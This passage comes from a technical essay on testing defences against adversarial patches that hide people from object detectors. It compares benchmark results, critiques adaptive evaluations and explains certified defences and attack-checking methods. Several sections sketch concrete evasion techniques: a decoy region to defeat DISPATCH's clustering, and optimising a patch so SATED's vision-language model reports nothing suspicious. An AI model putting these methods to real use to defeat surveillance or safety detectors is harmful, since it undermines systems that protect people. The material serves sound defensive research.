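| DIFFender | Regions that a diffusion model flags | 86.55% | 56.23% | 11.98% |

The results in the table come from a non-adaptive test, because the attacker did not know about the defence. Zheng and colleagues still call these patches a worst-case threat because the attacker had full access to the detector.

Two later papers tested some of the same defences while introducing new ones: Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DISPATCH*, and Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Positives Matter*. All three studies attacked the Faster R-CNN detector with patches that hide people, but they ranked the defences differently:

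| Defence | Zheng and colleagues, average over patches | Ma and colleagues, AdvPatch | Jing and colleagues, OBJ patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 51.0% | 57.9% |
| SAC | 65.8% | 59.7% | 81.8% |
| Jedi | 68.1% | 84.2% | 60.1% |
| NutNet | 84.0% | 85.2% | 72.1% |
| PAD | 80.1% | 91.4% | 88.1% |

Jedi adds 33 points in one study but only 2 in another. Ma and colleagues noticed that Jedi shrinks images to 224 by 224 pixels, which can weaken a patch even when Jedi fails to find it. NutNet had the best average in the 2025 benchmark, but in tests by Jing and colleagues it lowered Faster R-CNN's score on 8 of 11 patches. Jing and Wang also designed PAD, which did best among the older defences in those tests. These rankings evidently depend on the choice of patches and on settings, even without adaptive attacks.

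### Four ways to recognise a patch

LGS relies on smoothness. It looks for places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because early patches looked like coloured noise. The usual measure of roughness is total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$\mathrm{TV}(\delta) = \sum_{i,j} \lvert \delta_{i+1,j} - \delta_{i,j} \rvert + \lvert \delta_{i,j+1} - \delta_{i,j} \rvert.$$

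A row of pixels at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1 contributes 1.5 to this sum, and a row at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. To attack LGS, Zheng and colleagues added a smoothness term to the patch's loss. Most current attacks already include one to make patches easier to print, so the adaptive version presumably gave it more weight.

Jedi uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a region are. If a fraction $p_k$ of the pixels has brightness $k$, the entropy is

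$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k.$$

A wall of uniform brightness has an entropy of 0 bits, and a region with 16 equally common brightness levels has 4 bits. Jedi treats peaks in entropy as likely patches and fills them in from the surrounding image.

SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard learn from examples. SAC trains a network to mark the pixels that belong to a patch, Adyolo teaches the object detector a new class called "patch", and NAPGuard trains a separate detector. To attack Adyolo and NAPGuard, Zheng and colleagues added the defence's output to the attack's loss, so that the search lowers both the object detector's confidence in the person and the defence's confidence in the patch.

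PAD also segments the image, but it does not train on patches. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general-purpose network for outlining objects, and removes segments that differ in meaning and texture from their surroundings. Zheng and colleagues could not compute gradients through PAD, so they instead constrained the patch to stay consistent with its surroundings.

Generative defences compare the image with a network's reconstruction of it. NutNet trains an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it) to reconstruct only clean images. It splits the input image into blocks, passes each through the autoencoder, and masks the blocks that are reconstructed poorly. DIFFender uses a diffusion model, with one text prompt to locate the patch and another to restore what it covered.

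A defence can find the patch and still fail, because whatever replaces the patch can also cause detection errors. Ma and colleagues tested 873 photographs of printed patches that make detectors detect objects that aren't there. The SAC defence raised the success rate of untargeted attacks on the SSD detector from 31.5% to 43.7%. The PAD defence found the patches in the examples the researchers inspected, but some detectors then labelled the blacked-out areas as objects.

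A defence can also damage an image without lowering the detector's accuracy. Jing and colleagues show PAD, Jedi and NutNet removing faces and shop windows from street scenes while the detector still finds the pedestrians. Accuracy on clean images therefore understates the harm these defences do to a system that uses the images for anything else.

### The adaptive tests

Zheng and colleagues designed new adaptive attacks for four of the nine defences. For the other five, they repeated the attacks that the defences' designers had used.

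| Defence | Who designed the adaptive attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| LGS | Zheng and colleagues | Easily bypassed |
| Adyolo and NAPGuard | Zheng and colleagues | Vulnerable |
| PAD | Zheng and colleagues, without gradients | Largely unaffected |
| SAC | The defence's designers | Easily bypassed |
| NutNet | The defence's designers | More affected than DIFFender |
| DIFFender | The defence's designers | Relatively robust |
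| Jedi and Zmask | The defence's designers | Relatively robust |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that a defence is relatively robust if it uses a complex or random model, or if it looks for a property that all effective patches share. The claim about complexity and randomness is doubtful. They say that PAD's complexity makes gradients hard to optimise and that DIFFender's randomness complicates the search. These are obstacles to one kind of attack, much like the gradient masking that auditors got around in 2018, and they are not evidence that harmful patches are rare.

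The results closely track the quality of the attacks. None of the four defences in the robust group faced a new attack with usable gradients. LGS, Adyolo and NAPGuard did, and all three proved vulnerable. SAC and NutNet performed worse even under their own designers' attacks, so some of those attacks were effective. But earlier audits repeatedly found that designers' attacks missed much of the damage a stronger attack could do, and this benchmark did not include a search for stronger attacks on DIFFender, Jedi or Zmask.

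Those three defences also had the lowest averages of the nine before any adaptive attack. A defence that falls from 77% to 55% still scores higher under attack than one that falls from 57% to 50%, despite its larger drop. A comparison of robustness should therefore use the scores under the strongest attack, not the size of the drop.

PAD's result is especially hard to interpret. An attacker who lacks its gradients could still try BPDA. A search without gradients would also be possible, but PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, so a thousand trials on one image would take more than eight hours. This delay would deter an attacker with little computing power, but it does not limit how much damage the best patch could do.

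The attack on PAD also restricted the patch by hand. This restriction may have made the patch much less harmful before the defence acted on it, as clamping may have done in the driving simulator.

Because DIFFender is randomised, an attacker needs to average gradient estimates over many runs. Averaging $n$ estimates divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$, so if the noise in one estimate is ten times as large as the gradient, 100 runs of the diffusion model reduce it to the size of the gradient. The attack then takes about 100 times as much computation, but it remains possible. Zheng and colleagues also had to rebuild parts of DIFFender because the published code was incomplete, so their result may not hold for the original.

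Their argument about shared properties is more convincing. Zmask looks for unusually strong activity inside the detector, and a patch may need to cause such activity to work at all. If so, evading the defence would make the patch harmless. To test this for entropy, a tester could measure the most damage that a patch can do below each entropy limit $h$ with no defence in place:

$$F(h) = \min_{H(\delta) \le h} \mathrm{AP}(\delta).$$

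If $F$ is high at the limit that Jedi enforces, the rule gives real protection. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on $F(h)$, so a failed attack doesn't show that $F$ is high there. Low entropy also may not make a patch harmless, because the entropy formula ignores how the pixels are arranged. A patch of pure black and white pixels has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however intricate its pattern.

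### What naturalistic patches cost the attacker

Naturalistic patches are designed to look like ordinary pictures so that people don't notice them and defences don't detect them. Two attacks in the benchmark make them with generative networks. GNAP searches the latent codes of an image generator for a picture of a dog that hides the person wearing it from the detector. DM-NAP does the same with a diffusion model and a picture of a Pomeranian. Both attacks are changes of variables because they search over latent codes instead of pixels.

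The table compares them with three conventional attacks. The scores are AP for people, so a lower score means a more damaging patch.

| Defence | T-SEA | TC-EGA | AdvPatch | GNAP (dog) | DM-NAP (Pomeranian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.57% | 44.41% | 33.89% | 73.48% | 71.23% |
| SAC | 48.79% | 58.75% | 52.37% | 73.47% | 71.42% |
| PAD | 73.55% | 72.78% | 68.36% | 83.15% | 84.59% |
| Adyolo | 56.30% | 64.32% | 57.34% | 75.48% | 72.16% |
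| NAPGuard | 79.21% | 68.20% | 74.36% | 81.26% | 74.01% |
| DIFFender | 47.58% | 59.98% | 51.59% | 67.51% | 72.08% |
| NutNet | 68.03% | 80.16% | 72.32% | 80.50% | 81.32% |

Without a defence, AP is 73.48% under the dog patch and 36.57% under T-SEA, so looking natural seems to make the attack much weaker. SAC does not improve AP against the dog patch, and DIFFender lowers it by six points. Zheng and colleagues describe this as naturalistic patches evading the defences more effectively.

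That description is accurate if evasion means that the defence fails to help. But an attacker who wants to hide people cares about the final AP, and a conventional patch produces the lowest AP against all six defences in the table. Even with SAC running, T-SEA leaves AP at 48.79%, compared with 73.47% for the dog patch. Naturalistic patches make more sense for an attacker who also has to avoid being noticed by bystanders.

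The gap of 37 points is only a rough measure of how much an attack weakens when its patch must look natural, because the attacks use different search methods and each score is only an upper bound on the score under the best patch of its kind. A better search over a wider range of pictures might find natural patches that do much more damage.

Earlier work had attributed the success of naturalistic patches to their lack of unusual fine detail, which frequency rules rely on. Zheng and colleagues found little difference in high frequencies between naturalistic and conventional patches. They explain the results by how far a patch lies from those the defence has learned to recognise. They measure this with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images inside a neural network and is zero when those statistics match. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the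 conventional sets were 57 to 75 apart from one another and 149 to 173 from the naturalistic sets.

A patch can also be unfamiliar without looking natural. The TC-EGA patches for the YOLOv2 detector were unlike the other conventional patches, and NAPGuard scored 47.48% against them, compared with 72.87% against T-SEA. SAC scored 4.17% against AdvCloak, a rectangular patch from 2020. The attacker in these tests had not adapted to the defence, so even a non-adaptive test can reveal weaknesses in a learned defence if the patches are varied enough.

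Retraining supports this explanation. Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC, Adyolo and NAPGuard on their own patches, which raised AP by 15.09 points on average. Against AdvCloak, which was not in the training set, SAC's score rose to 71.29%, but Adyolo's rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%. But the test patches were made without knowledge of the retrained defences, so the gains show better coverage of existing patches and give little evidence about an attacker who makes new patches against the retrained model.

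### The simulator paper, rewritten

The December 2024 rewrite of the simulator paper studies defences that train a network to find and remove patches. Feng lists this version as *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*.

It first describes these defences in a common framework called OODSmoother. The name refers to out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike ordinary data and which the defences try to smooth away. The framework leads to a new adaptive attack that, according to the paper, breaks existing patch defences for object detectors. This fits the benchmark's finding about SAC, a trained segmenter of the kind the rewrite examines.

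The paper also proposes a defence, SemPrior, based on the premise that trained patch detectors struggle to learn semantic priors, or expectations about what belongs in a scene. For example, a square of coloured noise does not belong on a pedestrian's coat. SemPrior supplies these expectations explicitly. The reported gains are up to 40% for SemPrior alone and up to 60% when combined with existing defences, but these are best cases and do not show the typical gain.

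A defence based on meaning should be harder to evade than one based on saturation, because a greyscale patch still looks out of place on a coat. But the defence has to compute meaning from pixels, and an attacker can target that computation too. The naturalistic dog patches are already a step towards evading such a defence, since a picture of a dog on a shirt looks ordinary.

### Recent defences and their own adaptive tests

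DISPATCH repaints the whole image instead of searching for a patch first. It covers the image with a checkerboard mask, has a diffusion model fill in the covered squares from the visible ones, and repeats this with the opposite squares covered. It then measures how much repainting changed each pixel and sorts the pixels into two groups by the size of the change. It replaces the pixels in the group that changed more with their repainted versions.

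Across three detectors and three hiding attacks, DISPATCH raised mAP from 68.6% to 89.3%, compared with 87.2% for PAD. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the detector and knows the defence, and they report that DISPATCH remains strongly robust to adaptive attacks.

Any test of DISPATCH should include an attack on its sorting step. Suppose 95% of the pixels are background, at a distance of 0.05 from their repainted versions, and 5% belong to a patch at a distance of 0.20. The clustering method, k-means, puts the dividing line halfway between the two group averages, at about 0.13, and the defence replaces the patch. If the attacker turns a fifth of the patch into a decoy with colours unexpected enough to give it a distance of 1.20, the decoy forms its own group. The dividing line then moves to about 0.63, so the rest of the patch falls below it and stays in the image.

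| Part of the image | Distance | Without a decoy | With a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.05 | Kept | Kept |
| Patch | 0.20 | Replaced | Kept |
| Decoy | 1.20 | – | Replaced |

These numbers are invented, and real distances would take more than three values. The attacker would also have to make a patch that still works after losing the decoy. The example shows that pixels in one place can affect how the defence treats pixels elsewhere. An attack that only makes the patch look more natural would not exploit this.

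Jing and colleagues propose SATED, a defence that applies semantic priors through a language model that accepts images. They describe in words what adversarial patches tend to look like, and the model lists suspicious regions and checks whether each one fits the scene. SAM then outlines the regions, and an image generator paints over them. On three detectors, the average mAP under 11 kinds of patch was above 90%.

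Jing and colleagues report that an adaptive attack on SATED had "almost no attack effect". SATED may be robust to the attack, but the attack may also have failed because the language model writes its answer as text, so the final image has no direct gradient through that answer. An attacker could avoid this problem by optimising the patch to raise the probability that the model writes that it found nothing, because that probability does have a gradient with respect to the pixels.

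Some designers include adaptive attacks in training. *PatchZero* (2023) trains its patch detector in two stages to resist them. *PBCAT* (2025) favours training the object detector itself on attacked images, and warns that training against small changes to the whole image may not protect against patches. Training the object detector this way removes the separate rule that an attacker could evade, but its robustness still depends on the strength of the attack used in training.

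### How a certified defence proves its claim

ObjectSeeker, which Xiang and colleagues published in 2023, runs the detector on masked copies of the image without trying to recognise a patch. It draws horizontal and vertical lines across the image, and for each line it makes two copies, each with one side blanked out. With 30 lines in each direction, this makes 120 masked images. If there is one patch and it lies entirely on one side of some line, at least one masked image contains none of it.

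The proof relies on the fact that the patch's content cannot affect an image in which the patch is covered. Let $m(x)$ be the image $x$ with the area $m$ blanked out, and let $x'$ be the attacker's version, which differs from $x$ only inside a region $P$. If $m$ covers $P$, then

$$m(x') = m(x).$$

A tester can therefore run the detector on masked copies of the clean image to learn what it would find whatever patch an attacker placed in that region. ObjectSeeker's certificate covers a person if, for every region $P$ where the threat model allows a patch, some mask covers $P$ and leaves enough of the person visible for the detector to find them. This check doesn't require a search for the worst patch, so its result doesn't depend on the strength of the attacker's optimiser.

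The defence must also combine the boxes from all these images without letting the attacker suppress the correct one. ObjectSeeker discards a box $v$ from a masked image only if some box $b$ from the full image covers at least a share $\tau$ of it, because the two then probably show the same object. If $g$ is the person's true outline, the remaining box still satisfies

$$\lvert b \cap g \rvert \;\ge\; \lvert v \cap g \rvert - (1 - \tau)\,\lvert v \rvert.$$

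Zheng and colleagues used $\tau = 0.6$. If $v$ lies wholly on the person, $b$ must then cover at least 60% of the area of $v$, but $b$ could be as large as the whole image. The certificate shows that some box covers part of the person, which is weaker than the overlap AP requires.

### Limits on the number and size of patches

Patch size matters because a mask that covers a patch on a person also hides part of the person. Suppose a person spans columns 30 to 70 of an image and wears a patch from column 45 to column 55. Blanking out everything to the left of column 55 leaves 15 of the person's 40 columns visible. If the patch ran from column 40 to column 60, the mask would have to reach column 60, leaving only 10 columns, and the detector may no longer recognise a person. The same problem arises when the mask blanks out the image from the top or bottom.

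The number of patches matters even more. If two people stand apart, each wearing a patch, there may be no line with both patches on the same side. The defence could blank out two areas at once, but 120 masks form 7,140 pairs and 280,840 triples. Zheng and colleagues note that the computation ObjectSeeker needs grows exponentially with the number of patches.

ObjectSeeker's guarantee assumes a single patch, but Ma and colleagues put a patch on every person in the image. Under AdvPatch, Faster R-CNN's mAP was 18.4% with ObjectSeeker and 51.0% with no defence. They attribute the poor result to the broken assumption, which explains why the guarantee no longer applied but not why ObjectSeeker did worse than no defence. In the 2025 benchmark, ObjectSeeker scored 71.03% with two patches, almost the same as with one, so the settings or the particular attack may have contributed to the low mAP.

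DetectorGuard, the other certified defence in the benchmark, raises an alert when it detects signs of an object that the detector missed. An alert counts as a success for the defence, but it does not give the person's location.

### Why a lower score can support a stronger claim

Zheng and colleagues tested both certified defences with T-SEA patches in a restricted setting. The table shows AP for people with one patch.

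| Defence | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.20% | 43.67% |
| DetectorGuard | 68.50% | 70.63% |
| ObjectSeeker | 69.16% | 71.45% |
| PAD | 86.57% | 84.74% |
| NutNet | 87.42% | 86.12% |

PAD and NutNet score about 13 to 18 points higher than ObjectSeeker, and they may well be the better choice against the patches people use today. But every number in the table comes from one non-adaptive attack, so each is an upper bound on worst-case performance, including ObjectSeeker's 71.45%. The table does not include the level of performance that ObjectSeeker's proof guarantees.

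For a defence with a certificate, a tester can bound the share of people found from both sides:

$$\text{certified share} \;\le\; \text{share found under the worst allowed patch} \;\le\; \text{share found under any attack tried}.$$

Suppose a certified defence finds 70% of people under the attacks tried and has a certified share of 30%. Its worst case within the threat model is then between 30% and 70%. If a defence without a proof finds 86% under the attacks tried, its worst case could be anywhere from 0% to 86%. The certified share can understate robustness, because a defence may find a person under every attack in the threat model even though the masking method cannot prove it.

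A certificate covers only the kind of failure that its proof addresses. ObjectSeeker's certificate applies to attacks that hide objects, and Ma and colleagues left ObjectSeeker out of their tests of patches that create false objects. In the driving simulator, false boxes caused nearly all of the greyscale patch's damage, so this certificate would not have protected against the patch's main effect.

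Attackers can also avoid a proof by breaking its assumptions. He, Ma and colleagues (2024) designed DorPatch to evade both certified and ordinary defences. It spreads the altered pixels over the image and trains them to keep working when some are covered. Such an attack can succeed only on inputs that a correct proof doesn't cover, either because the patch exceeds the permitted size or number, or because the defence had no certificate for that image.

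## How to check that a failed attack means a strong defence

When an attack fails against a defence that has no certificate, the tester can check the attack by running experiments whose correct outcome is known in advance. If any of them gives a different outcome, the attack is at fault.

### Giving the attacker more

Several of these experiments rely on the same fact. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that an attacker may submit and $B$ a larger set that contains $A$. With $r$ as before (1 for correct handling, 0 otherwise),

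$$\min_{z \in B} r(z) \;\le\; \min_{z \in A} r(z),$$

because the attacker can still choose anything in $A$. The same goes for extra time and extra knowledge, which an attacker is free to ignore. If measured robustness goes up when the attacker gets more of any of these, the better-equipped attack has missed something.

Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting accuracy against the attacker's budget until accuracy reaches zero. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 and each may change by 0.5, the attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the curve levels off at 40% at that budget, the attack is broken. Pixel changes inside a patch are already unlimited, so the patch's area has to serve as the budget. A patch that covers the whole image replaces the scene, so the detector's score should be close to zero.

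More steps should eventually stop raising an attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest checking this by doubling the number of steps. They can think of few realistic attackers who could run 100 steps but not 1,000. With pixel changes of up to 8/255 on common sets of photographs, gradient attacks usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, though some cases have needed a million. A stalled attack also passes the doubling test. The signed attack in the two-feature example would stay at (0.5, 0.5) for any number of steps. Restarts catch some of these stalls, and Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well.

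A gradient attack should also beat random search, which uses less information. Carlini and colleagues propose trying a few hundred thousand random inputs on each of about a hundred images. If this finds adversarial inputs that the gradient attack missed, the gradients are probably misleading. If it finds none, the tester learns little, because random changes rarely fool even an undefended network.

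The driving simulator results fail the check on knowledge because the clamping attack used the exact colour limits and still did less damage than the greyscale attack.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences do not.

### Six signs of a failing attack

A tester can also look for problems with the attack while it runs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six signs of such problems that software can check for automatically, and suggests a remedy for each.

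| Sign | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software cannot compute it | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the input | Average the gradient over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial input but returns a different, harmless one | Return the best input found |
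| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a different step size |
| Transfer failure | The input fools the model that the attack used for its gradients, but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | A different loss |

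Pintor and colleagues applied these checks to seven defences, using 100 images for each. The original attacks left accuracy between 32% and 95%, and each attack showed at least one sign of failure. After the team repaired the attacks, no defence kept more than 9% accuracy. Silent success came from the PGD code in the four most widely used attack libraries. It affected 23% of images on one network with a deliberately jagged loss.

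An attack on an input-constraint defence can keep raising the loss on its own image, $L(z, y)$, while the repaired image that reaches the model, $f(z)$, hardly changes. To detect this transfer failure, the tester should record both $L(z, y)$ and $L(f(z), y)$ after every step. If only $L(z, y)$ rises, the attack is optimising the wrong quantity.

Pintor and colleagues say that an attack that shows none of the six signs may still be too weak, because the signs cover only known kinds of failure.

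### Planting an input that the attack should find

Another approach is to build a model that certainly has a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image. They keep all of the defended network except its last layer. They draw random points well inside the attacker's budget and a few on its edge, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. Once the new layer separates them perfectly, each point on the edge is an adversarial input by construction. The original attack has to find one of these points, or any other input within the budget that the new layer groups with them.

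They required a success rate of at least 95%, and the original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences fell short. One attack succeeded only 4% of the time, which the researchers traced to a part of the network that kept changing during the attack. Fixing that and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the success rate on the test to 100%, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

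If a defence rejects suspicious inputs, the planted points must also get past its detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this test, because the detector may rarely flag such points. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an input that the detector flags. On one defence, the original attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. A new attack scored 99% and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

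The test can mislead in both directions. Two flawed evaluations passed it. In one, the attack pushed images away from the network's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The test missed this flaw because the planted classifier makes no mistakes on clean images. Four stronger attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted, which suggests that better attacks on those defences exist.

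Exact rules would make planting harder. A random point near a loan application will almost never satisfy the instalment formula, so the tester would have to draw the other fields at random and compute the instalment from them.

### Checks for attacks under constraints

A single success rate does not show why an attack failed, so the tester should report how often the altered input obeys the rules, how often it fools the undefended model, and how often it does both. If 60% of inputs obey the rules and 50% fool the model, the share that does both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%. A share near 10% means the two goals conflict, and the tester should change how the attack combines them. If almost no inputs obey the rules, as with PGD on botnet records, the attack has not tested the defended model.

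If the defence repairs inputs, an attack can succeed even with an input that violates the constraints, so the useful comparison is between the damage each input does with and without the repair. An input that is harmless in both cases is not evidence that the defence works.

If somebody already has a feasible input that works, the attack should start from it. An attack that stores its best result can then never do worse than that input. If the attack quickly improves on it, the earlier failure probably came from a poor starting point. If the current input instead gets steadily less harmful, the cause is the attack's steps or the clamp.

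Switching off one rule at a time gives the attacker more freedom, so a new attack on the weakened defence should do at least as much harm. The tester can also loosen a rule gradually. Raising a saturation limit should never raise the detector's worst-case score, and once the limit is above the top of the scale, the score should match the score without the rule. This reasoning may not hold exactly for repairs. The rare-colour rule in the simulator also recolours background pixels that the attacker cannot touch, so removing it could help the detector slightly.

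To find out whether clamping is the problem, the tester can measure how much of each step survives it. Let $s^t$ be the step before clamping and $x^{t+1} - x^t$ the movement that remains afterwards. To a first approximation, the share of the intended gain in loss that the attack keeps is

$$q_t = \frac{\nabla L \cdot (x^{t+1} - x^t)}{\nabla L \cdot s^t}.$$

When $q_t = 1$, the clamp does not reduce the step's gain in loss, and when $q_t = 0$, it cancels that gain. A negative value means that the clamped step lowered the loss, making the attack worse. For the single pixel that drifted towards pale pink, the third step should have raised the loss by 0.25 but instead lowered it by 0.10, so $q_t$ was −0.4.

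A small positive value can be harmless. In the two-feature example, the raw-gradient attack at first kept only a tenth of each step's gain, but it still reached the best point in ten steps. A value of zero is ambiguous, because an attack stops moving both when it is stuck and when it has reached the best permitted point. Running the attack from other starting points can help tell these cases apart.

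### What AutoAttack automates

AutoAttack performs some of these checks automatically. According to Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence at one fixed budget. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes and use different losses. The third, Fast Adaptive Boundary, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square, is a random search. AutoAttack also prints a warning if the model behaves randomly or returns zero gradients. RobustBench, a leaderboard that relies on AutoAttack, flags a model when its accuracy is lower under Square than under the gradient attacks.

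AutoAttack fixes some common testing mistakes, such as running too few attack steps. One defence that Pintor and colleagues re-examined had kept 48% accuracy in a test with only ten steps of PGD, but either of AutoAttack's two PGD versions reduced that to zero. The two versions use different losses, which also helps. On a defence that rejects unstable images, one version left 68% accuracy and the other 3%.

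AutoAttack does not help much when a defence alters the input in a way that has no gradient. Pintor and colleagues tested JPEG compression in front of a network with a layer that distorts gradients. AutoAttack's PGD versions could not run on the whole system, so they attacked the network without the compression and passed the results through the defence. Accuracy stayed at 51% and 70%. An attack that used BPDA for both the compression and the distorting layer reduced it to 1%. They did not try Square, which might have done better because it needs no gradient. AutoAttack is also built for limits on the size of a change, so a tester would have to add any rule about saturation or loan instalments by hand.

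In a July 2026 study, Scionis and colleagues measure accuracy at every perturbation budget instead of just one. For each image, they take the smallest adversarial change found by any attack in a large pool. The sizes of these changes give the lowest accuracy that the pool can achieve at each budget, a curve they call the attack frontier. They then pick small groups of attacks that come close to this frontier with a fixed amount of computation.

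On 13 defences not used in the selection, the largest group of attacks came at least as close to the frontier as AutoAttack on all 13 for limits on the sum of the changes, on 12 for limits on their overall length, and on 10 for limits on each pixel. The differences were small at AutoAttack's own budgets. On average, measured accuracy was 0.6 points lower under the group than under AutoAttack for limits on the sum, 1.5 points lower for limits on length, and 0.2 points higher for limits on each pixel. AutoAttack therefore seems to have been close to the best known attacks on these classifiers. Its rankings were less reliable, as 17 of 20 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places when the budget for overall length varied.

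The frontier is only as reliable as the pool of attacks behind it, and every attack in this pool needs gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts, and they leave patch attacks and gradient-free attacks to later work. Against a defence that blacks out pixels, every attack in the pool could fail for the same reason and still appear to be at the frontier.

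### A retest of the simulator defence

A retest of the colour and frequency rules could build on the stronger attacks that Feng and colleagues suggested. It would use the same detector, three rules and thresholds, and optimise a patch for each of the 165 validation images.

The tester should first run the new attack on the undefended detector, where the original attack reduced mAP to 19.33%. If the new attack leaves mAP above that, it is too weak to test the defence. The Adversarial Patch attack in Armory looks like a better base for the new attack than Robust DPatch. The new attack's loss should reward confident false boxes, since these did nearly all the damage in the original study.

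Against the full defence, one run should start from the greyscale patch, which is a known success. The attack can first change the shade of the white cross and then introduce colour. In place of the cap on every pixel, it would pay a penalty for each window of 9 by 9 pixels that breaks the saturation rule:

$$P = \sum_w \min\left(\frac{\max(0,\; \hat{h}_w - 10)}{16},\; \frac{\max(0,\; s_w - 63)}{255}\right).$$

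Here $s_w$ is the window's mean saturation and $\hat{h}_w$ is a smooth estimate of its number of hues, which the attack needs because a plain count has no useful gradient. The formula takes the minimum because a window passes if it has either few hues or dull colours, so the attack needs to meet only the easier condition.

The attack can then alter only the pixels it needs to. A window with a mean saturation of 100 drops below the limit of 64 once 12 fully vivid pixels turn grey. Each pixel inside the patch also belongs to 81 overlapping windows, so the attack can search for pixels that bring many windows below the limit with little effect on the loss. The cross needs similar treatment, so the tester can narrow it bit by bit, running the real frequency rule each time, and stop just before the rule blacks out the patch.

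The attack doesn't need a clamp for the rare-colour rule, because the defence replaces rare colours itself. The attack can keep its colours unrounded and use BPDA for the gradient, so that small steps add up until they cross a gap between permitted colours.

The retest should use at least ten starting points. It should begin with 1,000 smaller steps instead of the original 100, then double the number of steps until mAP stops falling. After each step, the tester runs the real defence and stores the most damaging patch so far, judged by the detector's loss on the repaired image. Two side experiments would help to explain the 2022 result. The first would start the old clamping attack from the greyscale patch and record $q_t$, to show whether the clamp ruins a patch that works. The second would run a random search from the same patch to test the gradients.

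Before running any tests, the tester should decide how to interpret the results, including how large a difference counts as real. The tester can estimate that threshold by repeating runs and resampling the images.

| Result with all three rules | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| mAP falls to the undefended detector's score under the same new attack | Refutes the defence, because the rules give no measurable protection |
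| mAP falls clearly below 38% but stays above the undefended score | Refutes 38% as an estimate of robustness, though the rules may still help |
| mAP stays near 38% and the attack passes every check | Supports the defence as strongly as a test without a proof can |
| mAP stays near 38% but the attack fails a check | Settles nothing until the tester repairs the attack |

Even the third result would cover only attackers who leave the depth map alone.
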